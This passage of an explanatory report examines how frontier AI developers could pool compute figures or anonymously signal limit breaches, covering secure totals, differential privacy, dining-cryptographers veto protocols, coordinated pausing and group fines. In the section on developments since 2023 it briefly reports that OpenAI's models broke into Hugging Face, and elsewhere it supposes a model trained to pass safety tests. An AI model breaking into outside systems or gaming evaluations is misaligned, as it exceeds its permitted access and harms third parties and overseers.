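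When the totals are a year apart, growth makes a departing developer's compute somewhat harder to infer, but this mostly protects small developers. If E leaves and the other four report 285 units the following year, rivals who think the four have tripled their compute, give or take 5%, can infer that the four had between 90 and 100 units the year before. E could then have had anything from almost nothing to about 10. If A leaves instead, and the other four triple from 60 to 180, rivals can infer in the same way that A had between 37 and 43.

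A developer that leaves a pool, even in protest, can reveal more about itself than if it had stayed. Baccarini and colleagues studied a target with ten spectators. For a second calculation, six spectators returned with the same figures and four were replaced. This calculation disclosed additional information about the target, equal to 24% of the first disclosure if the target took part again and 52% if it stayed away. The researchers recommend replacing about half the participants between calculations, but the frontier AI industry doesn't have enough developers for that.

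### Rounding, ranges, delay and wider pools

Rounding is the easiest way to blur a total, but it has to be coarse to make much difference. Suppose B's estimate for each of its four rivals is typically off by 5 units. An exact total reduces the variance of each estimate by 25%, a total rounded to the nearest 10 by about 23%, and one rounded to the nearest 20 by about 19%. Rounding to the nearest 20 would also hide E's departure, because 95 still rounds to 100, but not A's, because the total would fall to 60.

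The group could instead publish a range, and the handbook has a formula for how wide it must be. For the p% rule, the upper end has to exceed the true total by at least

(p/100) × largest − (total − two largest)

For the uneven pool this is 12 − 5 = 7, so the range must extend to at least 107. B can then conclude only that the leader has at most 92 units, which is 15% more than its true figure. Offices often extend the range equally in both directions, here from 93 to 107. But if a pool always did that, readers could find the total by taking the midpoint. It would be safer to agree on fixed bands in advance and check that the total isn't too close to the upper edge of its band.

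Rounding a total or reporting it as a range makes compliance hard to check when the total is close to a limit. If two countries agree on a cap of 120 units, neither a total rounded to 120 nor a range from 110 to 130 shows whether the group complied.

Delay works well for some purposes because the industry is growing quickly. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, so a year-old total describes a much smaller fleet than the current one. By then the developers may also have released the models they were training. Old data is probably good enough for a verifier that only wants to follow long-term growth, but it arrives too late to help stop a dangerous training run. Delay also gives outsiders time to improve their own estimates, which makes subtraction more accurate. Epoch, for example, published its estimates for the end of 2025 in September 2026.

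Widening the pool would change little, because most of the additional companies would be small. If ten small developers join and B's typical error for each is 1 unit, the share of variance that the total removes for each of B's original rivals falls only from 25% to 23%. The best new member would be a large developer that outsiders know little about. Some Chinese companies, which Epoch's explorer doesn't cover yet, might qualify, but the total would then no longer be limited to American developers. A total for the companies that own the chips would also measure something different, and that pool would have only five members too. Epoch AI calculates that those five, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

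### Adding random noise

Differential privacy, which adds random noise to the total, is the only one of these methods that protects against rivals regardless of what they already know. A smaller value of its parameter, epsilon, gives stronger protection but requires more noise. With an epsilon of 1, changing one developer's figure can raise or lower the probability of any published result by a factor of at most about 2.7.

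The noise has to be large enough to hide the biggest contribution one developer could make. Suppose the group caps each input at 50 units and draws the noise from the Laplace distribution, a common choice that looks like a bell curve with a sharper peak and fatter tails. Its scale is the cap divided by epsilon, here 50, and its standard deviation (the typical size of the noise) is √2 times that, or about 71. The true total is only 100, so the published total would be between −15 and 215 nine times out of ten, and negative about 7% of the time.

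This total is too noisy to check a cap reliably. If the cap were 120, the group would appear to exceed it about a third of the time, even though its true total is 100. If its true total were 150, it would still appear to comply about 27% of the time.

With 1,000 companies averaging 20 units each, the same noise would be less than half a percent of the total. The method suits a national census much better than an industry with five large firms. A researcher quoted by NIST (2025), the US standards agency, says small groups "tend to stand out more" and may need more noise.

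The group could add less noise and accept a weaker guarantee. Noise with a standard deviation of 10 would leave the total reasonably useful, and it would halve what B learns about each rival if B's existing estimates are typically off by 5 units. But epsilon would be about 7, which means that changing one developer's figure could make a result more than 1,000 times as likely. The two assessments differ because differential privacy has to protect A even from a rival that already knows everyone else's figure, and B knows far less than that. A pool that adds moderate noise would therefore have to rely on an estimate of what its rivals know, which differential privacy was meant to make unnecessary.

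Publishing the same total repeatedly with new noise each time weakens the protection. Readers could average 100 such releases and reduce the typical error from 71 to 7. The group should draw the noise once for each total and reuse it.

Noise also complicates the sealed figures from the previous section, because a noisy total no longer matches the product of the developers' commitments. The group would have to seal the noise too and prove that it came from the right distribution. Nobody should know or choose the noise, since anyone who knew it could subtract it, and a developer subject to a cap would choose a negative number to lower the total.

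Researchers have tried to adapt the method to business data, where a few firms are far larger than the rest. One variant gives larger firms weaker protection, and *Slowly Scaling Per-Record Differential Privacy* (2024) defends this by arguing that large firms often have to make public statements about their confidential figures anyway. That argument is weaker for AI, where many developers now disclose less than they used to and the largest often needs the most protection.

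### An agreement between two states

Pooling doesn't help much if the parties are two rival states. Suppose one country used 100 units and the other used 60. If they compute a joint total of 160, each can subtract its own figure and learn the other's. The total still hides the split from third countries and the public, but each state is probably more worried about the other. Adding noise doesn't solve this, because with each country's input capped at 150 and an epsilon of 1, the noise would have a standard deviation of about 212, more than the total itself.

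The states could pool figures from individual developers instead of two national figures. With five developers in each country, a developer that learned the total would reduce the variance of its estimate for each of the other nine by only a ninth. But either government could order its own five companies to hand over their figures, then subtract their sum from the total to get the other country's national total exactly. Only the division of that total among the foreign companies would stay hidden.

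That may be enough if the secret is how the companies compare with one another. But then each country might as well run its own pool and publish its own total, so that both sides can see which country exceeded a limit. If the national total is the secret, for example because it indicates how much computing power the country could divert to military AI, neither arrangement protects it.

A third state helps only if it keeps its figure from the other two. If it shares its figure with a close ally among them, the two allies can subtract their figures from the total to learn the rival's. The rival would have good reason to assume that they do this, and to refuse to join.

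## Can one learn that some developer crossed a line without learning which?

One can learn that some developer crossed a line without learning which, provided that at least three developers take part and none gives itself away afterwards. Cryptographers have known since the 1980s how a group can find out whether any member has something to admit without finding out who, and the simplest method requires only coin flips.

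### Three diners and three coins

Chaum (1988), in *The Dining Cryptographers Problem*, imagines three cryptographers in a restaurant whose waiter tells them that somebody has already arranged to pay for their dinner. The payer is either one of the three or the US National Security Agency. They want to know whether it was the agency, but they respect each other's right to pay anonymously, so they do the following:

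1. Each pair flips a coin behind a menu, where only those two can see it.
2. Each diner says whether the two coins they can see are the "same" or "different".
3. A diner who paid says the opposite of what they see.
4. Everyone counts how often they heard "different". An odd number means that one of the diners paid, and an even number means that the agency did.

Three developers can use the same steps to find out whether any of them crossed a limit. Suppose A did. The coins it shares with B and with C both land heads, and the coin B and C share lands tails.

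| Developer | Coins it sees | True answer | What it announces |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (crossed) | heads, heads | same | different |
| B | heads, tails | different | different |
| C | heads, tails | different | different |

If everyone answers truthfully, the number of "different" answers is even, because either all three coins match and nobody says "different", or one coin differs from the other two and the two developers that see it say "different". A's reversed answer makes the number odd, so everyone learns that somebody crossed the limit.

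B still can't tell whether A or C reversed its answer. If the coin between A and C landed heads, A should have said "same", so A reversed its answer. If it landed tails, C should have said "same", so C did. B can't see that coin, and heads and tails are equally likely, so no amount of computing power would help.

The method fails when two developers have crossed. If C had also crossed, it would have announced "same", leaving two "different" answers, and the group would have concluded that everyone complied. The same error occurs with any larger even number of crossers. If each of five developers has an independent 10% chance of crossing, the check would miss about 18% of cases in which at least one crossed.

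### Making every "yes" count

Secure addition, described earlier, can fix this. Each developer that complied enters 0, and each one that crossed enters a random number from 0 to 999. As before, the group keeps only the last three digits of the sum. If A enters 417 and C enters 286, the result is 703. A could also have produced 703 alone, so a developer that complied can't tell whether one rival crossed or several. If the crossers entered 1 instead, the sum would equal the number of crossers. The random numbers will add up to 0 about once in a thousand times, but with 30-digit numbers this would practically never happen.

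A learns a little more than the others, because it can subtract its own 417 and see whether anything is left. If nothing is, A knows that all its rivals complied. *PriVeto*, by Bag, Azad and Hao, calls this the vetoer's advantage. It also describes a last player's advantage, in which whoever sends the last message can work out the result beforehand and change its own answer. In the coin version, a dishonest developer that speaks last can always make the number of "different" answers even, which hides everyone else's "yes" as well as its own.

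Broadbent and Tapp (2007), in *Information-theoretic security without an honest majority*, solve the last-speaker problem by repeating the coin version many times. In each round, a developer that crossed reverses its answer with a probability of one half. If at least one developer crossed, each round has a 50% chance of giving an odd result, no matter how many crossed. The group also changes the speaking order so that each developer speaks last in some rounds, when nobody can cancel its answer. With 20 rounds for each of five orders, or 100 in all, the chance of failing to detect a crossing is less than one in a million.

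Broadbent and Tapp also count a refusal to answer as a "yes", so nobody can block the check by staying silent. A developer whose network connection fails would then cause the check to return a "yes", but everyone would see which developer had not answered.

Later protocols need fewer messages. *The Power of Anonymous Veto in Public Discussion* (Hao and Zieliński, 2009) presents one that lets a council member veto a proposal without the other members learning who did it. It needs no private channels and takes two rounds of public announcements, which Hao and Zieliński prove is the minimum when the participants share no secrets beforehand.

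For example, suppose A, B and C pick the secret numbers 2, 3 and 5. Each developer adds up the secrets of those before it in the alphabet and subtracts the secrets of those after it, which gives −8 for A, −3 for B and 5 for C. Each then multiplies the result by its own secret. The products are −16, −9 and 25, which add up to 0. If B has crossed the line, it multiplies by a random number instead of its secret. If that number is 7, B's product becomes −21 and the sum becomes −12. In the real protocol, all these numbers are exponents, as in the sealed figures described earlier, so the developers can calculate with each other's secrets without seeing them. Each developer also proves in zero knowledge that it knows the number it used, which stops the last developer to report from cancelling a "yes".

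The protocol by Bag and colleagues also takes two rounds, but it binds every developer to its answer in the first, before anyone can calculate the result. It also removes the vetoer's advantage, so A would no longer learn whether it was the only vetoer. States should be more careful about how long the secrecy lasts. *Post-Quantum Anonymous Veto Networks* (Ding, Emery and colleagues, 2020) points out that a large quantum computer could break the anonymity of the earlier two-round protocols, and proposes replacements. An intelligence agency could save today's announcements and identify the developer that crossed the line years later, which it could not do with Chaum's coins.

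### What each answer reveals

A "no" clears every developer at once, so, as noted earlier, it hides no more than five separate proofs would.

A "yes" makes an outsider more suspicious of every developer. Suppose again that each of five developers has an independent 10% chance of crossing the line. The chance that all five comply is 0.9^5, or 59%, so the chance of a "yes" is 41%. After a "yes", the outsider's suspicion of each developer rises from 10% to 0.10/0.41, or 24%. A developer that knows it complied can conclude that at least one of the other four crossed. The prior chance of that was 34%, so it suspects each rival at 0.10/0.34, or 29%.

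| Developers | Chance of "yes" | Outsider's suspicion of each | A compliant developer's suspicion of each rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19% | 53% | 100% |
| 3 | 27% | 37% | 53% |
| 5 | 41% | 24% | 29% |
| 10 | 65% | 15% | 16% |

With only two developers, one that complied knows for certain that the other crossed the line, so the method cannot hide a breach by one of two rival states from the other. In larger groups, developers that complied can narrow down the suspects by sharing that fact. If B, C and D all complied and tell each other so, they put the probability that A crossed at 53%, and the same for E. If E also complied and tells them, they know it was A.

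However, developers are rarely equally likely to cross the line. If the limit is on training compute, the largest developer is the obvious suspect. Suppose outsiders think A has a 30% chance of crossing and the others 5% each. A "yes" multiplies each probability by about 2.3, raising A's to 70% and the others' to 12%. If only A could afford such a large training run, a "yes" would identify A.

Asking about several limits also narrows down the largest figure. In the running example, asking whether anyone exceeded 30, 50, 40 and 35 would show that it is between 35 and 40. The group should therefore agree on one limit in advance and refuse to test others.

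### How a crosser can give itself away

Banking has an example of anonymous disclosures that did not stay anonymous. In August 2007, the Bank of England made two loans from its emergency lending facility without naming the borrower, and both times the borrower was identified as Barclays. After the first loan, of £314 million, the Wall Street Journal soon named Barclays, citing unidentified sources, according to MercoPress' *Barclays borrows from BoE standing lending facility* (2007). Later that month, the Bank announced the second loan, of £1.6 billion. Central Banking's *BofE lends £1.6 billion from standing facility* reports that the pound fell 0.4% against the dollar after the announcement. Barclays identified itself the day after it took the loan and blamed a fault in a payment system, according to Central Banking's *Barclays revealed as BofE borrower*.

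*Is There Discount Window Stigma in the United Kingdom?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2016) explains that Barclays was not in financial trouble, but that other banks reportedly became reluctant to borrow in case people thought they were in trouble. The Bank of England now waits longer before it publishes its total lending. Barclays' name came out through a leak and then its own statement, not through a calculation. An AI developer is also vulnerable to leaks, because its staff would know that it had crossed the limit.

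Even a total without names can help people guess who contributed to it. The US Federal Reserve used to publish its weekly emergency lending by district. Armantier, Cipriani and Sarkar (2024), in *Discount Window Stigma After the Global Financial Crisis*, say this could help identify individual borrowers. The Federal Reserve now reports this lending for the whole system, but Kelly (2024), in *Weekly Fed Report Still Drives Discount Window Stigma*, argues that its weekly publications still reveal too much. Armantier and colleagues found that between 2014 and 2024 some banks paid more to borrow elsewhere, even though those that used the Federal Reserve's facility were less likely to fail than a typical bank. AI developers might similarly avoid a test that could force them to answer "yes", even if the problem it found would be easy to fix.

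Developers' visible behaviour can reveal almost as much as a leak. Suppose each of five developers has a 10% chance of having crossed the line, and a developer delays its next model 80% of the time if it has crossed and 20% of the time if it hasn't. An outsider who learns that at least one of the five has crossed would put the probability that developer A did at 24%. If A then delays a launch and the other four don't, that probability rises to 81%. The compliant developers could also deliberately expose A by proving their own compliance.

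The group can reduce these risks by running the check on a fixed schedule, such as the first day of every month. If developers ran it only when one of them had something to report, the timing might point to a test that A had just finished. But with a monthly check, the group could learn of a dangerous model up to a month late. A rule that makes every developer stop the same work after a "yes" would help more, because A would then behave like everyone else.

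### Pausing when any developer's model fails a test

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes a rule of this kind. Developers would test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as discovering software vulnerabilities or developing biological weapons. If one developer's model failed, the others would pause related work too. The paper doesn't propose hiding which developer's model failed, but some parts of the scheme could work without identifying the developer.

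| Step | Would an anonymous "yes" be enough? |
|---|---|
| 1. Developers or auditors test frontier models | Yes, if somebody makes sure that the tests take place |
| 2. The developer whose model fails pauses its work | Yes, if it pauses voluntarily. To enforce the pause, somebody has to know who it is |
| 3. Other developers hear of the failure and pause similar work | Partly, because they need to know what counts as similar |
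| 4. Investigators study the model and the developer makes it safer | No, the investigators need access to the model |
| 5. Developers resume once the models are safe enough | Partly. Any developer whose model is still unsafe could veto the restart anonymously |

A bare "yes" causes trouble in the third step because it doesn't describe the dangerous model. Alaga and Schuett want other developers to pause only models that are similar to it, for example in architecture, size, training data or compute. Without those details, the others would have to pause all their frontier models, which would be a far greater burden. The group could ask a separate question for each type of danger and each size of model, but if only A trains models of the largest size, a "yes" for that size identifies A.

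At the fifth step, the developers could repeat the anonymous check until nobody objects to restarting. But Alaga and Schuett expect the decision to need a broad judgment of each case, including whether the developer understands the dangerous capability and has taken adequate precautions. A developer's wish to resume work could bias its own judgment of these questions.

They describe four versions of the scheme, which differ mainly in who spreads the news and who enforces the pause:

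- **Voluntary pausing:** developers publish their test results, and public pressure persuades them to stop.
- **A pausing agreement:** developers sign a contract to notify each other and pause, with penalties for breaking it.
- **A mutual auditor:** one organisation tests everyone's models, notifies the other developers of a failure and decides when work can resume.
- **Legal requirements:** a regulator does the notifying and can fine developers that don't comply.

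A developer can't stay anonymous if the results are published or if it sends the warning itself. An auditor or regulator could pass on the warning without naming the developer, and still use the name to investigate. Alaga and Schuett consider the mutual auditor particularly promising because it would benefit society and has a realistic chance of being adopted. A group that trusts one auditor doesn't need Chaum's coin-flipping protocol, since the auditor can announce that some developer's model failed.

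The cryptography becomes useful when the developers can't agree on a single auditor, which is likely if they come from rival countries. Alaga and Schuett also consider letting each developer choose its own auditor and pausing every developer if any auditor finds a failure. Those auditors could run the anonymous check among themselves. Each would know only its own client's result, and all would learn whether to call a pause. They would first have to agree on a common threshold for failure, which Alaga and Schuett expect to be difficult.

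### False alarms

Developers have an incentive to misuse an anonymous alarm that stops the whole industry. Alaga and Schuett worry that developers that have fallen behind might trigger a pause to catch up, and that leaders might trigger one dishonestly to hold back their competitors. The developer that triggered the pause would have to stop too, but it would lose little if its next model were months away or if it secretly kept training.

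Anonymity removes much of what would deter a developer from faking a failure. Alaga and Schuett want developers to protect whistleblowers and to run their tests transparently so that other researchers can check them. They think faking a failure would probably require several teams to cooperate, which makes exposure more likely. With an anonymous check, one executive might be able to enter a false "yes" alone, and outsiders wouldn't know which company's tests to examine.

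Even rare abuse would make a false alarm likely. If each of five developers has a 2% chance of raising one in any month, the group has a 70% chance of at least one in a year. Alaga and Schuett also fear that people will take justified warnings less seriously if earlier ones seem exaggerated. An anonymous warning is especially easy to dismiss, because the public can't see the model that caused it.

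Chaum proposed a way to catch participants who jam his system. Honest participants send decoy messages, and if somebody garbles one, the group can reveal the coins for that round and look for the culprit. This doesn't catch a developer that enters a false "yes", because that developer hasn't garbled anything. Its message looks exactly like a real warning, and the group can't check it without revealing who sent it.

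Verified inputs would prevent the simplest lies. If a checker signs each developer's sealed figure, and each developer proves that its answer matches that figure, a developer with 20 units can't claim to have exceeded 30, and A can't deny that it did. The two-round protocols don't provide this by themselves, because their proofs show only that a developer followed the rules for sending a "yes" or a "no", not that its answer is true.

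Verification can't stop a developer from triggering a genuine "yes" on purpose. With a compute limit, the developer would have to pay for an enormous training run. With a test of dangerous capabilities, it might only have to fine-tune an existing model to be good at cyberattacks and submit it. The result would be correct, and the group would have to pause.

Verification also doesn't make the test itself reliable. A developer might train a dangerous model to pass, or keep it away from the auditor. False alarms become more likely as the group grows. If a harmless model fails 5% of the time, a round of tests on five harmless models has a 23% chance of producing at least one failure, which would stop everyone. A human checker would also know who had crossed the line. To keep the name from everybody, the developers would need an automatic check, such as a zero-knowledge proof, and no such proof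 is ready for frontier training runs, let alone for tests of dangerous capabilities.

### The idea since 2023

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that in June 2026 Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies then signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", which urged the US government to support an international framework that could slow development. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the petition's wording.

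OpenAI also paused its own training after its models broke into Hugging Face. That was close to the second step of the 2023 scheme, although the pause followed a real break-in rather than a failed test. Axios doesn't mention any agreement requiring other developers to pause too. It would have been hard to keep OpenAI anonymous anyway, because Hugging Face could investigate the attack itself.

The petition's signatories say that no developer can slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". During a joint pause, the group could regularly ask whether anyone had continued training. A "no" based on verified inputs would reassure all of them, and they would have little reason to mind that it revealed everyone's compliance. After a "yes", each compliant developer would know that a rival had broken the pause, but not which one, and would have to decide whether to keep its own training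 on hold.

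## Can a rule be enforced when only the total is known?

A regulator that knows only the total can still enforce a joint limit, but it has to penalize every developer when one of them breaks it. Economists worked out how to do this in the 1980s. Their evidence comes from workplaces, polluted rivers and laboratory games, and only some of it applies to AI.

Suppose the five developers agree to use at most 100 units of training compute a year, divided as before into 40, 25, 20, 10 and 5. Each would gain by exceeding its share, because the extra compute would improve its own models. If the total is 110, the verifier knows that at least one developer exceeded its share but can't tell which.

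### Why the fines have to leave the group

Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, studied a similar problem in the workplace. Suppose five people run a workshop and split everything it earns. They can see the earnings, but not how hard each person works. Holmstrom proved that no way of dividing the money will get all five to work as hard as would be best for the group.

*Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) explains why. When everyone works at the best level, a member who slacks a little saves effort worth about as much to them as the workshop loses in earnings. So if earnings fall by $10, the slacker would have to lose at least $10 in pay to be deterred. Nobody knows who slacked, so all five members have to lose $10 each, or $50 in total. But the members have agreed to share out all the earnings, so their total pay can fall by only $10.

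The same argument works for any number of members, n. Let s_i(x) be member i's pay when the workshop earns x. To deter a small loss of ε, each member's pay must satisfy, approximately,

s_i(x) − s_i(x − ε) ≥ ε

Adding this up over all members gives nε on the right. The left side adds up to only ε, because total pay always equals total earnings. So ε would have to be at least nε, which is possible only if n is 1.

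The solution is to pay each member an agreed wage if earnings reach the target and nothing if they fall short, and to let somebody outside the group keep the rest. For AI developers, this means the fines must go to someone outside the group. If all five paid $11 million into a fund and then divided it equally, each would get its $11 million back.

Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, points out that once earnings fall short, all the members would rather cancel the contract and keep the money, so they need an outsider who will insist on collecting it. But the outsider then profits when the group fails. A treaty therefore shouldn't pay one state's fines to its rival, which would gain by disputing every total.

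Holmstrom's proof also assumes that people care only about how much they earn on average. Rasmusen shows that the money can stay in the group if its members dislike risk enough. In one version, the group fines a randomly chosen member and divides the fine among the others. Each of five developers would then have a one-in-five chance of paying, say, $40 million and a four-in-five chance of receiving $10 million. The average is zero, so the lottery deters only developers that dislike risk. Rasmusen finds that punishing everyone except one randomly chosen member, who gets all the money, works in more cases. Either lottery would probably do little to deter a company that can easily absorb the loss.

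### A tax on everyone's pollution

Farms along a river pose a similar problem, because a regulator can measure the pollution in the water but often can't tell which farm it came from. Segerson (1985), in *Uncertainty and Incentives for Nonpoint Pollution Control*, whose better-known journal version appeared in 1988, proposed charging each farm according to the pollution in the river. If X is the measured total and L is the limit, a farm pays

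- t(X − L) + k when the total is above the limit
- t(X − L) when it is at or below the limit

Here t is a tax rate and k is a fixed fine. When the total is below the limit, the first part is negative, so the farm receives a subsidy. The regulator can use the tax, the fine, or both, and can set different amounts for different farms.

The tax works because each farm faces the full cost of the pollution it adds. If t equals the harm done by one more unit, a farm will cut its pollution until a further cut would cost it more than the harm avoided. This holds even though the other farms pay too. Holmstrom's obstacle doesn't apply because the payments don't have to add up to the damage, and the regulator keeps the difference.

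Segerson assumes that farms are indifferent to risk and that each one chooses its best response to what it expects the others to do. The regulator also needs to know what it costs each farm to pollute less, how much harm the pollution does, and how each farm's efforts affect the river. Each participant's effect on the total is much easier to determine with compute, because every unit a developer uses adds exactly one unit. The cost of using less is harder to determine, since a regulator would have to guess what extra compute is worth to each developer, and the developers have good reason not to tell it.

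A more important difference is that the regulator samples the river itself, whereas a pooled total is only as reliable as the checks on each developer's input.

### What one developer's breach costs the others

Suppose B uses 35 units instead of 25, so the total is 110, and gains $10 million from the extra 10 units. To deter this, B's own payment has to exceed $10 million. If the regulator sets it at $11 million and has to charge all five developers the same amount, the group pays $55 million, and the four that kept to their shares pay $44 million of it.

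Charging larger developers more would seem fairer, but could increase the total fine needed to deter overruns. If each developer paid in proportion to its share of the cap, and E could also gain $10 million by overrunning, the group's total fine would have to exceed $200 million to deter E, which has only 5% of the cap. A would then have to pay more than $80 million whenever anyone broke the cap.

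Enforcement also depends on whether the fine grows with the overrun. With a flat fine of $11 million each, a developer that expects another to break the cap has no reason to comply, because it will have to pay anyway. If all five overrun, each gains $10 million and pays $11 million, leaving it $1 million worse off than if everyone had complied. But a developer that alone returned to its share would lose its $10 million gain and still pay the fine. Taxing each developer $1.1 million for every unit by which the total exceeds the cap gives it a reason to comply, because giving up its 10 extra units saves it $11 million, more than the $10 million it gains from them, whatever the others do.

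A flat fine must also be larger when the total is hard to measure. A wrong estimate of how efficiently the chips ran could make a compliant group appear to be over the cap, or hide a real breach. Overrunning must therefore raise a developer's *expected* payment by more than $10 million. If the regulator fines the group 50% of the time when one developer overruns, and 10% of the time when nobody does, overrunning adds 40 percentage points to the risk of a fine. The fine must then exceed $10 million divided by 0.4, or $25 million per developer.

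| Chance of a fine if one developer overruns | Chance of a fine if all comply | Minimum fine for each | Average yearly cost to each if all comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | $10 million | 0 |
| 90% | 5% | $11.8 million | $0.6 million |
| 50% | 10% | $25 million | $2.5 million |
| 30% | 20% | $100 million | $20 million |

In the last row, a developer in a fully compliant group pays an average of $20 million a year, twice what it could gain by breaking the rule. The regulator could reduce false alarms by acting only when the measured total exceeds 105, but developers could then often exceed their shares by a few units without penalty. Developers might also use less than their shares to lower the risk of a fine.

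Rasmusen and Zenger (1990), in *Diseconomies of Scale in Employment Contracts*, find that small teams can write more efficient contracts than large ones when an employer sees only their joint output. A rule should likewise be easier to enforce in a group of five developers than in a larger group, because one developer's overrun is a larger part of a small group's total and so is presumably easier to tell apart from measurement error.

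### Would anyone join?

A developer that intends to comply still has to worry about the other four. If each of them has a 5% chance of overrunning in a given year, there is a 19% chance that at least one will. With perfect measurement and a fine of $11 million, the developer can expect to pay about $2 million a year for other companies' breaches. It can't reduce that cost because, without individual figures, it doesn't know which rival to put pressure on.

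Segerson notes that a farmer can avoid the tax only by leaving farming. A national law could bind AI developers in the same way, although some might move abroad. But developers can decline to join a voluntary pool, and states can decline to sign a treaty. The most careful developers would lose the most by joining, because they would pay for others' breaches and never commit their own. A voluntary pool could therefore end up with the members most likely to overrun.

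A tax combined with a subsidy would be easier to accept. If everyone keeps to the cap and the measurement errors are as often too low as too high, the taxes and subsidies cancel out over time. But the subsidy is expensive. At $1.1 million a unit, a total of 90 would entitle each of the five developers to $11 million, so the government would pay $55 million for a reduction of 10 units. Segerson warns of this expense, which arises because every polluter in effect gets credit for the whole reduction.

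The subsidy also rewards collusion. If one developer gives up another unit, it loses about $1 million in value, but the group receives $5.5 million. The five could agree to cut far below the cap and split the profit. They could also collect the $5.5 million by leaving a unit out of their reports instead of giving it up.

### What happened in the laboratory

Economists have tested these schemes in laboratory games, where participants earn real money and the experimenter can see everyone's choices. Spraggon (1998), in *Exogenous Targeting Instruments as a Solution to Group Moral Hazards*, tested four versions and found that some could bring the group's total to the target. But none ensured that individuals complied, so people who made the right choice could still face heavy fines.

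Spraggon (2007), in *Exogenous Targeting Instruments Under Differing Information Conditions*, describes a similar game. Six people each chose a number that stood for their pollution. A higher number earned the person more, up to a maximum, and the six maximums added up to 600. The target for the group's total was 150. Every member paid 0.3 for each unit the total was above the target and received 0.3 for each unit it was below. In some groups, all six had a maximum of 100, and each could earn the most by choosing 25. In others, three members had a maximum of 125 and three had 75, and their best choices were 50 and 0 respectively.

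The participants also knew different amounts about each other. The table gives the average group total, based on three sessions for each combination.

| | Knew only their own earnings table | Also knew the group's size | Also knew everyone's earnings table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six equal members | 151 | 175 | 158 |
| Three large and three small | 197 | 175 | 170 |

All the groups got most of the way from 600 to 150. The middle column most resembles a pool of AI developers, who know who the other members are but not how much those members value extra compute. In that column, both kinds of group overshot the target by about 17%, though the results varied too much for Spraggon to be confident that the unequal groups exceeded it. The unequal groups were clearly above the target in the other two columns. Developers are very unequal, so a regulator might have to set its cap somewhat below the level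 it wants.

Under the game's formula, compliant members are fined for another member's breach. When all six equal members choose 25, each earns 13.75. If one of them chooses 100 instead, the total rises to 225 and every member pays a fine of 22.5. The cheat still makes 2.5 because its extra pollution raises its earnings before the fine, but each of the others ends up with a loss of 8.75. Compared with full compliance, each compliant member is 22.5 worse off, twice the cheat's drop of 11.25.

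It also shows how profitable collusion could be. If all six choose 0, each earns 50, more than three times what they get by hitting the target. A member who went back to 25 alone would gain only 1.25 more, so members have little incentive to break such an agreement.

*Efficiency of nonpoint source pollution instruments* (Cochard, Willinger and Xepapadeas, 2005) compared several schemes in an experiment where the polluters also suffered from the pollution. A tax on total pollution with no subsidy was very efficient and reliable, and a flat group fine was fairly efficient. The combined tax and subsidy had very unreliable effects and left participants worse off than no regulation. This is a good reason to drop the subsidy from a compute pool, even though developers would then be less willing to join.

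Flat fines have had mixed results. A thesis on these schemes, *Exogenous targeting instruments for eliciting efficiency in groups*, reports that many studies found groups missed the target under Holmstrom's all-or-nothing contract. One likely reason is the trap described earlier, in which nobody complies because nobody expects the others to. Talking can help people out of this trap, and Vossler, Poe and colleagues (2006), in *Communication and Incentive Mechanisms Based on Group Performance*, found that flat fines worked better when participants could communicate.

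If members can talk to each other, the regulator may also be able to charge them less. Suter and colleagues proposed dividing the usual tax by the number of polluters, so that the group pays for the damage once instead of each member paying for all of it. In the running example, each developer would pay $2.2 million for B's overrun instead of $11 million. That charge alone wouldn't deter B, so the five would have to agree to keep to the cap for their common benefit and then stick to the agreement.

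Sarr, Bchir and colleagues (2016), in *Nonpoint source pollution*, tested this idea on 192 students in groups of eight. Each student would earn the most by choosing 19, but the group would earn the most if everyone chose 8. Some groups could exchange written messages for three minutes after every four rounds. Groups that talked for free cut their pollution, as Suter and colleagues had found earlier. When the researchers charged 200 points for each discussion, about 70% of what a member stood to gain from a round of full cooperation, groups cut their pollution less.

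Other groups voted on whether to hold a discussion, and only those who voted for it had to pay. Groups that approved one cut their pollution about as much as groups that talked for free, but the voting groups held fewer discussions, especially at the higher price. When the price was only 10 points, people who voted against talking tended to pollute more. A developer's repeated refusal to discuss a cap might be a similar sign, although the developer could also have legal reasons to refuse.

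These results are encouraging for small groups, but the stakes were tiny. Sarr and colleagues mention earlier research in which repeated communication stopped working when more money was at stake. A developer that could gain a lead over its rivals would have much more reason to break its word than a student who could win a few points.

### Two treaties with group limits

Governments have agreed to group limits, but the two best precedents don't rely on a total alone. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol, which limited greenhouse gas emissions for 2008 to 2012, let countries combine their targets. Under Article 4, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *Kyoto Protocol to the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1997), every country in a group counts as having met its target if the group's total emissions stay within the combined limit. If the group exceeds that limit, each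 country is responsible for its own emissions level, which the members must set in advance in their agreement.

Applied to the five developers, this rule would treat the following years very differently:

| | A | B | C | D | E | Total | Who is responsible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed level | 40 | 25 | 20 | 10 | 5 | 100 | |
| Year 1 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 5 | 5 | 100 | Nobody |
| Year 2 | 40 | 35 | 20 | 10 | 5 | 110 | B, for 10 units |
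| Year 3 | 40 | 35 | 20 | 5 | 5 | 105 | B, for 10 units |

In the first year, D's unused compute offsets B's overrun. In the third year it isn't enough, so B is liable for its full 10 units even though the group is only 5 over. The four compliant developers are never liable for B's overrun, which removes the main objection to joining.

However, the arrangement needs individual figures. The Kyoto Protocol required each country with a target to have a national system for estimating its emissions, so an overrun could be traced to a country. A pool of developers would need some way to reveal individual figures after a breach. The group would also have to decide how much to publish about the agreed levels. Kyoto's secretariat told all the parties the terms of each joint agreement, but in a pool of developers, rivals could infer from those terms roughly how much compute each member planned to use.

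Two other rules in Article 4 would be useful in an AI agreement. A joint agreement stays in force for the whole commitment period, so a country can't leave when the group is about to miss its target. If countries act together through a regional organisation, a change in its membership doesn't affect existing commitments. Without similar rules, a developer could avoid the consequences of a bad year by leaving the pool or merging with a competitor.

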